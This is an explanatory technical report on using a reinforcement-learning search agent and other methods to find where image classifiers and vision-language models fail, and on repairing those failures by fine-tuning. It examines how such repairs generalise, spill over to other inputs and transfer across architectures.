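# Local fine-tuning repairs of classifier failure regions and their transfer across architectures

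## Failure regions, local repairs and three kinds of transfer

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its mistakes are seldom spread evenly across pictures. A network with good average accuracy may fail on most photographs of one kind, such as those taken at dusk with a tilted camera. A developer who finds such a weak spot can train the network a little further on examples of it, which software engineers call model repair. Two open questions are how the extra training affects the rest of the network's behaviour and, for anyone who runs more than one network, whether a repair developed for one design works on a different one.

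In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) trained a search agent to find the conditions where a trained network fails most. A person then chose which of those failures mattered, and the researchers fine-tuned the network on examples of the chosen failures. They did this with three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2), two text summarisers and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

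### From pixels to probabilities

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn pixels into features, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarises the picture. The last layer turns the features into one score per class. If *h* is the list of features, the scores are

$$z = Wh + b$$

where *W* is a table of weights with one row for each class and one column for each feature, and *b* holds one constant per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function makes them into probabilities that add up to one,

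$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the network's answer is the class with the largest probability. Weights, in *W* and in all the earlier layers, are the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections in which they sit. For ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs, there are 1,000 classes and so 1,000 rows in *W*.

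AlexNet, ResNet and EfficientNet are all convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image so that the same edge detector, for example, works at every position. AlexNet, from 2012, is the simplest of the three. *Theano-based Large-Scale Visual Recognition with Multiple GPUs* (2014) describes it as five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers (in which every output depends on every input) and a softmax layer. The two fully connected layers each output 4,096 numbers (*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2017). Krizhevsky (2014) estimates in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* that fully connected layers held about 95% of the parameters in convolutional networks of the time.

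He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They added shortcuts that carry a block's input *x* past the block and add it to the result. The block then computes *F(x) + x*, so its weights need to supply only the correction. This let them train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet. In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) used a computer search for much of the network's design. The search tried up to 1,000 candidate networks and rated them on accuracy, training speed and size.

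A vision transformer uses self-attention instead of the sliding grids. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches (a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16) and processed them like words in a sentence, with self-attention layers in which every patch can draw on every other. Each layer of a convolutional network has the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together built in, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from data.

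For the repairs below, the most important difference is a mundane one, the number of features that reach the last layer.

| Network | Features entering the last layer | Weights in a 1,000-class last layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4,096 | 4.1 million |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2.0 million |
| EfficientNetV2, small version | 1,280 | 1.3 million |
| Vision transformer, Base version | 768 | 0.8 million |

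Networks with different architectures usually differ in other ways. The three classifiers that Sagar and colleagues used have ImageNet accuracies of 56.5%, 80.9% and 85.8%, and they were trained differently. Tan and Le, for instance, enlarged the images and strengthened the data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) as they trained EfficientNetV2. If ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2 fail on different images, the cause could be the architecture or the training.

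### What counts as a failure, and where

Sagar and colleagues define failure with a yardstick that the user may choose. A function *m* scores an output, *y*<sub>human</sub> is the output that a person specified (here, the correct label), and *y* is the output of the network. The network fails under concepts *C* if

$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\, m(y) \mid C\big) > \epsilon$$

that is, if the gap between the two scores exceeds a tolerance ε, which may be zero. The concepts *C* are the conditions of the test, such as how dark the picture is.

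For classification, Sagar and colleagues mention cross-entropy as a possible gap, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A correct answer can have a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. Suppose the network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.40 on a goldfish photograph, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes. The answer is correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. On a second goldfish photograph, "goldfish" gets 0.45 but "starfish" gets 0.50, so the answer is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.80. With a tolerance of 0.85, the correct answer would count as a failure and the wrong one would not. In their classifier experiments, Sagar and colleagues measure accuracy instead, so a failure there is a wrong label. The 16 repair methods in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, by You, Mo and colleagues (2025), use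 the same definition.

A classifier might do well on ordinary photographs but badly on dark, rotated ones. To find that weakness systematically, a tester picks a few controlled changes and tries them in combination. The set of all possible combinations is the concept space. Sagar and colleagues used five levels each of rotation, darkness and saturation (the strength of the colours), in steps of 5 degrees, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively, which gives 125 combinations. These can be pictured as points in a cube, with the unchanged photograph at one corner. Our classifier fails where darkness and rotation are both high, at almost any saturation, and this connected part of the cube is a failure region. Where there is no such adjustable change, any group of inputs that a person can describe can serve as a failure region. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) targets groups such as all the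 pictures of one class that a network mistakes for one particular other class.

The choice of concepts limits which failures a search can find. A search over rotation, darkness and saturation will not test for fog, which can greatly reduce accuracy. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a handwritten-digit classifier whose accuracy is 96.5% on clean images and 20% on foggy ones. Sagar and colleagues accept this limitation and leave the choice of concepts to people who know the application. In their example, someone testing a detector of parked aircraft in aerial images already knows that the light and the viewing angle will vary.

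The failure probability of a region is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the network fails. The distribution makes a great deal of difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our classifier mislabels 62% of dark, rotated photographs and 20% of all others, and that dark, rotated photographs make up 2% of what its users send in. The overall failure probability is then 0.02 × 0.62 + 0.98 × 0.20, or about 0.208. A repair that brought the region down to 20% would lower the overall figure to 0.200. On a test set with the users' mix of pictures this repair would hardly show, and on a test set of dark, rotated photographs it would look like a triumph. (The failure scores that a search agent produces are something else again. They rank the changes by how much the agent prefers them, and are not failure probabilities even when they add up to one.)

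### Local repair and fine-tuning

A local repair is a change to the weights that is meant to remove the failures in one region and leave other behaviour as it was. Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements. The repaired network should be right on the failure inputs used in the repair (efficacy) and on similar inputs that were not used (generalisation). It should behave exactly like the old network on dissimilar inputs (locality), and the repair should not take too long to compute. Read strictly, locality also requires keeping the old network's mistakes on dissimilar inputs. A repair for dark photographs that also fixed some foggy ones would violate it, even though this is an improvement.

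One could retrain the network from scratch with the failure inputs added to the original data. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that this can take days or weeks, that the original data may be private or lost, and that the new network may have new faults in arbitrary places. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights instead. At each step, the training program computes how the error on a small set of new examples would change with each weight, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The risk is drawdown, a loss of accuracy on the old data in exchange for accuracy on the new examples.

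A developer also has to decide which weights may move. In ResNet50 there are 25.6 million in all. Fine-tuning only the last layer moves about 2 million of them and leaves the features alone. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and freezes the old ones. LoRA, the adapter that Sagar and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion, keeps a weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

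$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and an inner width of 4, that means 6,144 trainable numbers where the full matrix has 589,824.

Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of the classifiers. If fine-tuning changes *W* by Δ*W*, the logits of a picture with features *h* change by Δ*W h*, plus a constant for any change in *b*. This change depends on darkness and rotation only through *h*, so a bright, upright photograph whose features resemble those of the failure photographs will get about the same change in its logits, whether or not that is wanted. And if the earlier layers give a dark, rotated goldfish the same features as a dark, rotated starfish, no choice of *W* can give them different logits.

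### What "the repair transfers" can mean

Suppose the repaired ResNet50 correctly labels new dark, rotated photographs that were not used in the fine-tuning. The repair has then generalised to new inputs on the same model. Ishimoto and colleagues test for this by keeping the repair images separate from the test images, but You and colleagues point out that some published methods used part of the test set for the repair itself. Without this kind of generalisation, there is little worth transferring. Even strong results on ResNet50, however, are not evidence about EfficientNetV2. A claim that the repair generalises *across architectures* needs a second network, and it can mean any of three things.

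Procedure transfer is the claim that the same recipe also works when run afresh on a second network. A new search finds that network's own worst region, and fine-tuning follows. The transfer succeeds if the failure probability in that region falls on new photographs without rising elsewhere by more than an agreed limit. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) includes a test of this kind, using one repair agent on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. When the agent knew there was a fault, it repaired the network in 41 of 42 runs. However, these were deployment faults, such as flipped kernels or a rotated input, and undoing one restores a network that worked before, whereas a natural weakness on dark photographs has no earlier working state to restore.

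Some repair methods cannot run on another architecture. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for repairing whole regions at once requires piecewise-linear activation functions, but the vision transformer's feed-forward layers use a smooth one. Other methods run but correct few errors. Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne, a repair method that did not originally support transformers, to a vision transformer. It corrected on average 17.1% of the targeted errors on unseen images, against 74.7% for their own transformer method. The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, which altered 472 weights while Arachne altered about 11. Negative results for fine-tuning are harder to interpret because the outcome depends heavily on the learning rate and other settings. As Sotoudeh and Thakur note, a bad outcome does not rule out that better settings exist. Sagar and colleagues remark that no single fine-tuning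 technique suits all architectures, so some readjustment seems unavoidable. How much readjustment is allowed before it counts as a different method is a matter of convention.

Data transfer means that failure inputs found on one model help repair another. For example, someone searches ResNet50, collects the dark, rotated photographs on which it fails, and fine-tunes EfficientNetV2 on them. The data transfers if EfficientNetV2 then fails less often on new photographs from that region. It should also fail less often than a control copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning on randomly altered photographs, because otherwise the improvement could come from any extra training.

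Weight transfer takes the difference between the repaired and old ResNet50 weights, converts it into a form that fits EfficientNetV2, and adds it to that network's weights. The conversion may use ordinary pictures to match the two networks' features. It must not involve fine-tuning EfficientNetV2 on the failure photographs, because those photographs could then explain the improvement, and the result would be data transfer. The transfer again succeeds if it lowers the failure probability on new photographs from the region and does little harm elsewhere.

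One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose ResNet50 fails on dark, rotated photographs and EfficientNetV2 fails on pale, upright ones. The procedure may transfer perfectly, since each search finds its own region and each fine-tuning repairs it. The data do not transfer, because EfficientNetV2 already labels the dark photographs correctly. Now suppose both networks fail on dark, rotated photographs, but EfficientNetV2 does so rarely enough that the search misses the region. Then the procedure has failed on EfficientNetV2, but the photographs from ResNet50 might still repair it.

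Even where the photographs work for both networks, the weight change may not. A last-layer repair of ResNet50 is a 1,000 by 2,048 matrix, while the last layer of the small EfficientNetV2 is 1,000 by 1,280. Matching the sizes is probably easier than matching the features. He and colleagues' networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers all end in 2,048 features, so one could add the last-layer repair of one to another without conversion. But each network learned its features separately, so nothing makes the seventeenth feature of one correspond to the seventeenth feature of another.

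## Finding the inputs most likely to fail

To repair a classifier's weakness on dark, rotated photographs, a developer first has to find it among the 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation. Sagar and colleagues trained a second neural network, the search agent, to do this. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns which combinations cause mistakes by trying them and receiving a numerical reward.

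### A search agent rewarded for confident mistakes

The agent is a deep Q-network. Given a photograph *s*, it outputs a number *Q(s, a)* for each alteration *a*, an estimate of the reward that will follow if the program alters the photograph in that way. One training step goes like this:

1. The program takes a random photograph from ImageNet and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It picks one of the 125 combinations, either at random or by taking the highest Q-value.
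3. It alters the photograph accordingly and runs the classifier on the result.
4. It computes a reward from the classifier's answer and stores the whole step in a memory.
5. It adjusts the agent's weights on a sample of stored steps, so that the Q-values move towards the rewards that actually followed.

At first every pick is random. The exploration rate then falls gradually, but only to 0.6. If this rate is the share of random picks, as is usual for such agents, most picks are still random at the end.

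The reward depends on the classifier's confidence *c*, the largest of its softmax probabilities:

$$R = \begin{cases} K \ln \dfrac{c}{1-c+\delta} & \text{if the label is wrong} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if the label is right} \end{cases}$$

*K* is a scaling constant, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With *K* = 1, a wrong label earns about 2.9 at 95% confidence and 0.4 at 60%. Below about 27% confidence, a wrong label earns less than a right one, and with 1,000 classes a classifier's confidence can easily fall that low.

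So the agent learns to look for confident mistakes, which are not necessarily the most frequent ones. Suppose one alteration makes the classifier wrong on 40% of photographs, always at 95% confidence, and another makes it wrong on 60%, always at 60% confidence. The average reward is 0.58 for the first and −0.16 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the first, even though it causes fewer failures. This is defensible because confident mistakes are harder to catch, but it means that the alteration with the highest Q-value does not always have the highest failure probability.

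The search has a broad phase and a fine phase. In the broad phase (macroscopic exploration), the agent can jump to any of the 125 combinations in one step. Once a person has chosen an area to inspect, the fine phase (microscopic exploration) starts from a known combination and alters the photograph by small fixed amounts until the classifier fails. Its reward is the one above, minus 5 for every step, so the agent learns to reach a failure quickly. When the fine search starts from an unaltered photograph, it shows how small a change is enough to change the classifier's answer. On ResNet, the fine search mostly used strong darkening with little rotation or change of saturation. Sagar and colleagues conclude from this that darkness contributes most to the failures.

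### What the failure counts can support

Sagar and colleagues compared the agent with random search and two simple strategies. The last column below, added for this report, shows how many of 1,000 *unaltered* photographs each network would get wrong, based on its ImageNet accuracy.

| Network | Failures found by random search | Failures found by the agent | Expected errors on 1,000 unaltered photographs |
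|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33 | 499 | 435 |
| ResNet50 | 22 | 153 | 191 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 13 | 109 | 142 |

The agent found 15 times as many failures as random search on AlexNet, 7 times as many on ResNet50 and 8 times as many on EfficientNetV2. The simple strategies did little better than random search and never found more than 44 failures.

These counts are puzzling next to the last column. Sagar and colleagues timed their searches over 1,000 steps. If the counts come from the same runs, random search found 33 mistakes in 1,000 tries on a network that mislabels 435 of every 1,000 unaltered photographs. Even the agent's counts for ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2 are lower than unaltered photographs should give. Perhaps the photographs were easier than the usual test set (training images, for example), or the counts cover something narrower than wrong labels. Either way, the counts should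 not be read as error rates.

The comparison is also unfair because the baselines, as Sagar and colleagues describe them, select which ImageNet class to test next, whereas the agent selects the alteration. A fairer baseline would apply random combinations of alterations to the same photographs.

A high failure count can also come from an agent exploiting one weakness repeatedly, as Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*. Their agent writes questions about pictures for a vision-language model, a network that answers such questions in words, and earns a reward when the answer is wrong. With no reward for variety, 66.7% of its valid questions got a wrong answer, but it kept reusing a few templates such as "How many...". When the researchers also rewarded variety, the rate fell to 47.6% and the number of distinct skills tested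 rose from 108 to 126. Sagar and colleagues' search doesn't reward variety, though its large share of random picks should help prevent the same repetition.

An agent may not be necessary for a space of only 125 combinations. On Sagar and colleagues' desktop computer, 1,000 steps of random search took 10 seconds with AlexNet, 26 with ResNet50 and 288 with EfficientNetV2. At that speed, testing every combination on 400 photographs would take about 9 minutes, 21 minutes and 4 hours, and would give a failure rate for each combination. A learned search is easier to justify in large spaces. Sagar and colleagues went up to 15,625 combinations, for which the same exhaustive test of EfficientNetV2 would take three weeks.

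### Failure scores are not failure probabilities

To show a person what the agent has learned, Sagar and colleagues put its Q-values through a softmax:

$$P(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}$$

They average the results over many visits and plot them, with brighter points for higher values. They call these values failure probabilities, but the values are only failure scores, which rank the alterations.

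Suppose there are only four alterations, with Q-values of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their scores are 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. If a repair lowers the first Q-value to 1 and changes nothing else, all four scores become 0.25. The last three scores more than double because the scores must add up to one, even though the classifier behaves exactly as before under those three alterations.

Conversely, a repair could help everywhere without changing any score, for example by lowering all four Q-values by 2. The scores also depend on the units of the reward. Doubling all rewards would make the Q-values 6, 2, 2 and 2 and raise the first score from 0.71 to 0.95, with no change in the classifier.

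Sagar and colleagues report that fine-tuning EfficientNetV2 lowered the peak at the repaired alteration, and that new, lower peaks then appeared at other alterations. These new peaks do not by themselves show that the repair shifted failures to those alterations, because new peaks can appear even when the classifier has improved on every alteration. For example, suppose a repair lowers the Q-values of four alterations from 3, 1.5, 1 and 1 to 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The second alteration now has the highest score, which has risen from 0.15 to 0.32 even though its Q-value has fallen.

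Some of the movement may also be noise. Two agents trained on the same unrepaired classifier will not learn identical Q-values, so the peak might move between them too. Training several agents on that classifier would show how far the peak moves without a repair. Finding out whether failures have become more common under another alteration requires measuring the failure probability there before and after the repair.

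### Estimating a real failure probability

Such a measurement starts with a fixed input distribution. For the region of dark, rotated photographs, this might be: take a random photograph from a labelled set that played no part in the search or the fine-tuning, then alter it by a random combination from the region. If the classifier is wrong on *k* of *n* such photographs, the estimate is *p̂ = k/n*, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

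$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 248 errors in 400 photographs, the estimated error rate is 62% and the interval runs from 57% to 67%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many photographs.

The photographs have to be new because a search picks out combinations that did badly by chance as well as those on which the model often fails. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes Revelio, a system that tests vision-language models on scenes built from concepts such as "cyclist", "far" and "foggy". It tries each combination of concepts on five images and counts it as a failure mode if the model is wrong on at least three. A combination with a true failure probability of 20% meets this threshold by chance about 6% of the time, so about 12 out of 200 such combinations would be counted as failure modes.

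Chaudhary and colleagues then re-tested the ten worst combinations from each search on 20 new images each. In driving scenes, the worst combinations from the stronger of their two search methods failed on 94% to 100% of the new images, depending on the model. Many of the indoor results did not hold up. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other method had flagged about 8% of the indoor combinations it tried, but the ten worst failed on only 2% of the new images. Chance is very unlikely to explain this drop, because the search's five-image test would flag a combination with a 2% failure probability only about once in 13,000 tries. Something probably differed between the search and the re-test, perhaps how the image generator drew the scenes.

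Wrong or debatable labels also inflate the estimate. Two of the researchers checked 200 indoor images, including 21 on which the model's answer had been marked wrong. Of those 21, 4 did not show the intended scene, and 7 had a debatable "correct" answer because they showed a toddler near a covered electrical outlet and the cover was often hard to see. About half the apparent failures were therefore not clearly model errors. Altered ImageNet photographs could inflate the estimate in the same way if some are too dark for a person to name the object.

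Rare failures need a different way of sampling. Suppose a classifier fails on half the photographs of some extreme kind, which makes up one in 1,000 of its inputs, and on nothing else. Its overall failure probability is 0.05%. A random sample of 2,000 inputs contains one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, propose to train a search agent first and to use what it learned to sample failures more often. The estimate then corrects for the oversampling:

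$$\mu \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *p* is the real distribution of inputs, *q* is the distribution the tester samples from, and **1**<sub>F</sub> is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. In the example, if half of the 2,000 photographs are of the extreme kind, each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The classifier will fail on about 500 of them, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.05%, with an interval of only about 0.046% to 0.054%.

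The method depends heavily on *q*. The 1,000 ordinary photographs in the sample each have a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure among them would triple the estimate. The estimate would omit any kind of failure that *q* never produces.

### How other methods decide where to look

Sagar and colleagues' agent finds combinations of conditions within a space that a person defined in advance. Other methods take their conditions from labelled pictures, an image generator or a list of concepts, and each source misses different ones.

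*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses labelled pictures the classifier has not trained on. A separate network, CLIP, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers in one shared space. For each class, the method fits the flat boundary in this space that best separates the pictures the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The failure direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and pictures further along it should be harder for the classifier. Because captions are in the same space, the method can also select the caption that best describes the hard pictures. CLIP's space does not depend on the classifier being tested, so one could also use it to check whether two architectures share a failure direction.

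In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the pictures that the method flagged as likely errors. The method found this pattern without being told to look at gender. But it can only find conditions that already occur in the labelled pictures, so it will miss a weakness on dark photographs if none are included. It also assumes that a flat boundary roughly separates the errors from the correct predictions, and it gives only one direction per class. If a classifier fails on both dark goldfish and goldfish in bowls, the method will find at most the more prominent weakness.

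An image generator can produce conditions that are scarce in the data. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (*Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, 2022) trained the generator StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of which they had blurred and made noisy. The generator has many internal settings, and each tends to control one visible property. For each setting, they computed how much a small change lowers the classifier's score for the true class, averaged over many generated digits. They then turned up the most influential settings one at a time until the probability of the true class fell to 0.50.

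Of the ten most influential settings, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The researchers had planted the noise themselves, but not the deformations or the hidden parts, and no one had to list these in advance. The method assumes that the generator covers the conditions that matter and that the label stays correct as the picture changes. The second assumption is doubtful for deformations, because a 3 that bends far enough becomes an 8. The method also needs access to the classifier's weights, so it cannot be used on models that outsiders can only query.

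Revelio needs no such access, but people have to write the list of concepts (30 for driving and 33 for indoor scenes) and the rules for the correct answers. Thirty concepts already allow about a billion combinations. Its simpler search method, beam search, starts from single concepts and repeatedly extends the five most promising combinations by one more concept. It ranks a combination *C* by

$$V(C) = \hat{f}(C) - \lambda \max_{C' \in \Sigma} J(C, C')$$

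where *f̂* is the failure rate on the five images, Σ is the set of combinations already chosen in this round, and *J* is the share of concepts that two combinations have in common. The second term keeps the search from choosing five near-copies.

Beam search relies on the assumption that a combination with many failures will still have many after it is extended. Chaudhary and colleagues' data include an exception. If the effects of an obstruction and a traffic cone were independent, the model should have failed on 39.7% of scenes with both, but it failed on only 5.7%. Their second method therefore uses only half its budget for beam search. It then chooses what to try next using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the failure rates of untried combinations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in driving scenes, 38% of randomly chosen combinations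 counted as failure modes, compared with 48% for beam search and 60.5% for the second method.

Sagar and colleagues had come to the opposite view of such methods. They tried Bayesian optimisation, which also predicts untried points from tried ones, and found that it tended to get stuck at a local optimum and handled discrete choices badly. Chaudhary and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it needs too many model runs. The two views are easier to reconcile given how many tests each group could run. AlexNet can label an altered photograph in about a hundredth of a second, so an agent can make thousands of failed attempts, whereas Revelio had 1,000 queries for each search, most of them to commercial models.

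Jain and colleagues' question-writing agent needs no list of conditions. It started from 1,000 ordinary photographs and moved by itself from plain questions about whole objects to questions about textures and relative positions. *FuzzingRL* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the questioner also improves from round to round. Questions that an agent has just made up have no answer key, so this kind of search relies on another model to judge whether each answer is wrong. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, the model that did the final scoring agreed with human judges on 75% of the answers.

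## Fine-tuning on those inputs

A failure search ranks alterations, but someone still has to decide which are worth repairing. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose object detector fails as often in snow as in rain. If the car will only drive in a tropical city, its developer can ignore the failures in snow. In their method, a person looks at the failure scores in a three-dimensional plot, clicks on points to see sample failures, and selects the alterations to repair. In practice, this takes one to four choices.

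Sagar and colleagues define a repair as successful if the average gap between the correct and the actual output shrinks under the selected alterations. They set no condition for the other alterations, and they acknowledge that removing one failure may make another worse. To address this, they select the new peak and fine-tune again.

### The recipe for the classifiers

For all three classifiers, Sagar and colleagues train only the last layer, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for fine-tuning, changes the weights in small steps, and the learning rate sets their size. Momentum adds 90% of the previous step to each new one, so steps in the same direction would grow to as much as ten times their original size.

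They give two reasons for this recipe. The earlier layers already extract good features, which the repair can reuse, and a low learning rate should preserve accuracy and leave the rest of the failure landscape unchanged.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of photographs or epochs (passes through the photographs) for the classifiers, although they give epochs for the summarisers (3) and Stable Diffusion (4). Anyone repeating the repair would have to look for these numbers in the released code, FailureShiftRL, or choose their own. They matter because how far the weights move depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. For example, ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can move them as far as a hundred steps at 0.1.

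### Why a last-layer repair spills over

The effect of one training step on any other picture follows from the formula for the logits, *z = Wh + b*. Suppose the step uses a single picture *x* with features *h*. Let *p* be the list of predicted probabilities for *x*, and *y* a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. With cross-entropy as the error, the gradient for the logits is *p − y*, and the gradient for the weight table is (*p − y*)*h*<sup>⊤</sup>. A step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

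$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(p-y)\,h^{\top}$$

Now take another picture *x′* with features *h′*. The step changes its logits by

$$\Delta z' = \Delta W\,h' = -\eta\,(p-y)\,(h\cdot h')$$

The inner product *h · h′* multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the two pictures have similar features. If the constants *b* are also trained, *h · h′* becomes *h · h′* + 1. The direction of the change at *x′* depends only on the mistake at *x*, and the label of *x′* does not appear in the formula.

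Here is an example with invented numbers. All features have length 1, so *h · h′* is the cosine similarity, and the learning rate is 1. The picture *x* is a dark goldfish. The network gives the true class, goldfish, a probability of 0.2 and starfish 0.8. The step raises the goldfish logit by 0.8 and lowers the starfish logit by 0.8. This raises the goldfish-minus-starfish margin by 1.6, from ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, to about 0.21, so the network now classifies the picture correctly.

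The picture *x′* is a starfish that the network classified correctly by a margin of 1.0. If its feature similarity to the dark goldfish is 0.9, its margin shifts by 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 towards goldfish, and the network now misclassifies it. If the similarity is 0.2, the shift is only 0.32, and the network still classifies it correctly. The shift equals the original margin at a similarity of 0.625.

If *x′* were a second dark goldfish, wrong by 1.0, the same shift of 1.44 would correct it. The similarity that lets a last-layer repair generalise to new goldfish also causes the starfish to be misclassified.

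The margin at *x′* moves (*h · h′*) / (*h · h*) times as much as the margin at *x*, whatever the learning rate. A lower rate makes both moves smaller, so the network needs more steps to classify *x* correctly. This helps avoid overshooting, but by the time the goldfish margin has moved by the necessary 1.39, the similar starfish's margin has still moved by 1.25.

The search agent makes this somewhat worse because it selects for confident mistakes. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 95%, the true class has at most 5%, and the repair must move the margin by at least 2.94. The same repair moves the margin of a picture with a similarity of 0.9 by at least 2.65.

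Since *h* and *h′* come from the layers below, the spillover depends on the architecture and its training. For example, the same goldfish and starfish photographs could have a similarity of 0.9 in ResNet50 and 0.2 in EfficientNetV2, in which case the same repair would make only ResNet50 misclassify the starfish. In AlexNet and ResNet50, a function sets negative values to zero before the last layer, so *h · h′* is never negative. A step that favours goldfish over starfish on one photograph therefore does so, at least slightly, on nearly every other photograph. A vision transformer's last features can be positive or negative, so the same step can favour starfish over goldfish on some photographs.

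The changes from several repair photographs add up. Dark starfish photographs in the repair set counteract the effect of dark goldfish photographs, which is a good reason to include many classes. Since *p − y* is positive for every class except the true one, each step lowers the logits of all the others, so the logit of a class missing from the repair set can only fall.

A loss of this kind may be easier to undo than it looks. *Fine-Tuning Is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai et al., 2024) studied classifiers that were fine-tuned on only some of their classes and became much worse at the rest. The features for the remaining classes were often better than before. The loss came from a mismatch in scale between the logits of the two groups of classes, and a simple correction of the logits after training recovered the lost accuracy. A last-layer repair does not change the features, so the same correction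 could plausibly help there. It would not help the starfish in the example if both classes were in the repair set.

### Early layers, late layers or all of them

The recipe changes the last layer, which is the furthest from the pixels that darkness, rotation and saturation alter. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether that is the right layer to change. They fine-tuned one block of layers at a time, froze the others, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole network.

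The best block to train depended on what had changed. It was the first block for corrupted pictures, a middle block for new kinds of object within the old classes (such as vegetables the network had not seen before), and the last layer when the relation between features and labels changed. In one test of this last kind, which swapped the labels of ten classes, training the best single block gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for training the whole network.

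The corruptions included changes in brightness and saturation, so they are the closest match to Sagar and colleagues' alterations. On small images from ten classes, the network's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 79.9% after training every layer and to 82.8% after training only the best block. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 rose from 18.2% to 50.7% with full fine-tuning and to 51.6% with the best block alone, a difference of less than a point. The ImageNet test used 5,000 photographs, five per class, and ten epochs, which gives some idea of how much data and training such a repair can need.

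A second experiment shows more directly what training only the last layer cannot repair. Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a 26-layer ResNet, then trained one part at a time. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Damaged part | First block trained | Second block trained | Third block trained | Last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
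| First block | 92.5 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 33.7 | 87.8 |
| Second block | 27.7 | 92.6 | 59.7 | 34.8 | 91.9 |
| Third block | 27.2 | 46.6 | 92.1 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 37.4 | 61.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.3 |

When the first block was damaged, retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%, because the features it received no longer separated the classes well. Weight noise is an artificial fault, and a dark photograph probably damages the features less. Still, the table suggests that if a last-layer repair barely works, training for more epochs may not be enough.

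Lee and colleagues also explain the pattern with a network of two layers that predicts a number,

$$f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$$

where *B* is the first layer, *v* the last and φ the function that sets negative numbers to zero. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix *A*, then replacing *B* with *BA*<sup>−1</sup> undoes it exactly. Changing *v* alone may not, since *φ(BAx)* can lack information that the answer requires. If darkening halves every pixel value, for example, the first layer only has to double its weights.

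But ordinary pictures also pass through the doubled weights, so in this small model their predicted numbers double too. A first-layer repair can therefore work very well on the dark photographs and still harm predictions on other pictures. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on new pictures with the same kind of shift, not on the original, clean pictures, so we can't rule out this harm in real networks from their results. We can tell which layers best remove a failure, but not which do so with the least harm to other pictures. A first-layer repair may well do less for rotation than for darkness, because even if a convolutional layer learns tilted edge detectors, the layers above still receive a tilted arrangement of edges.

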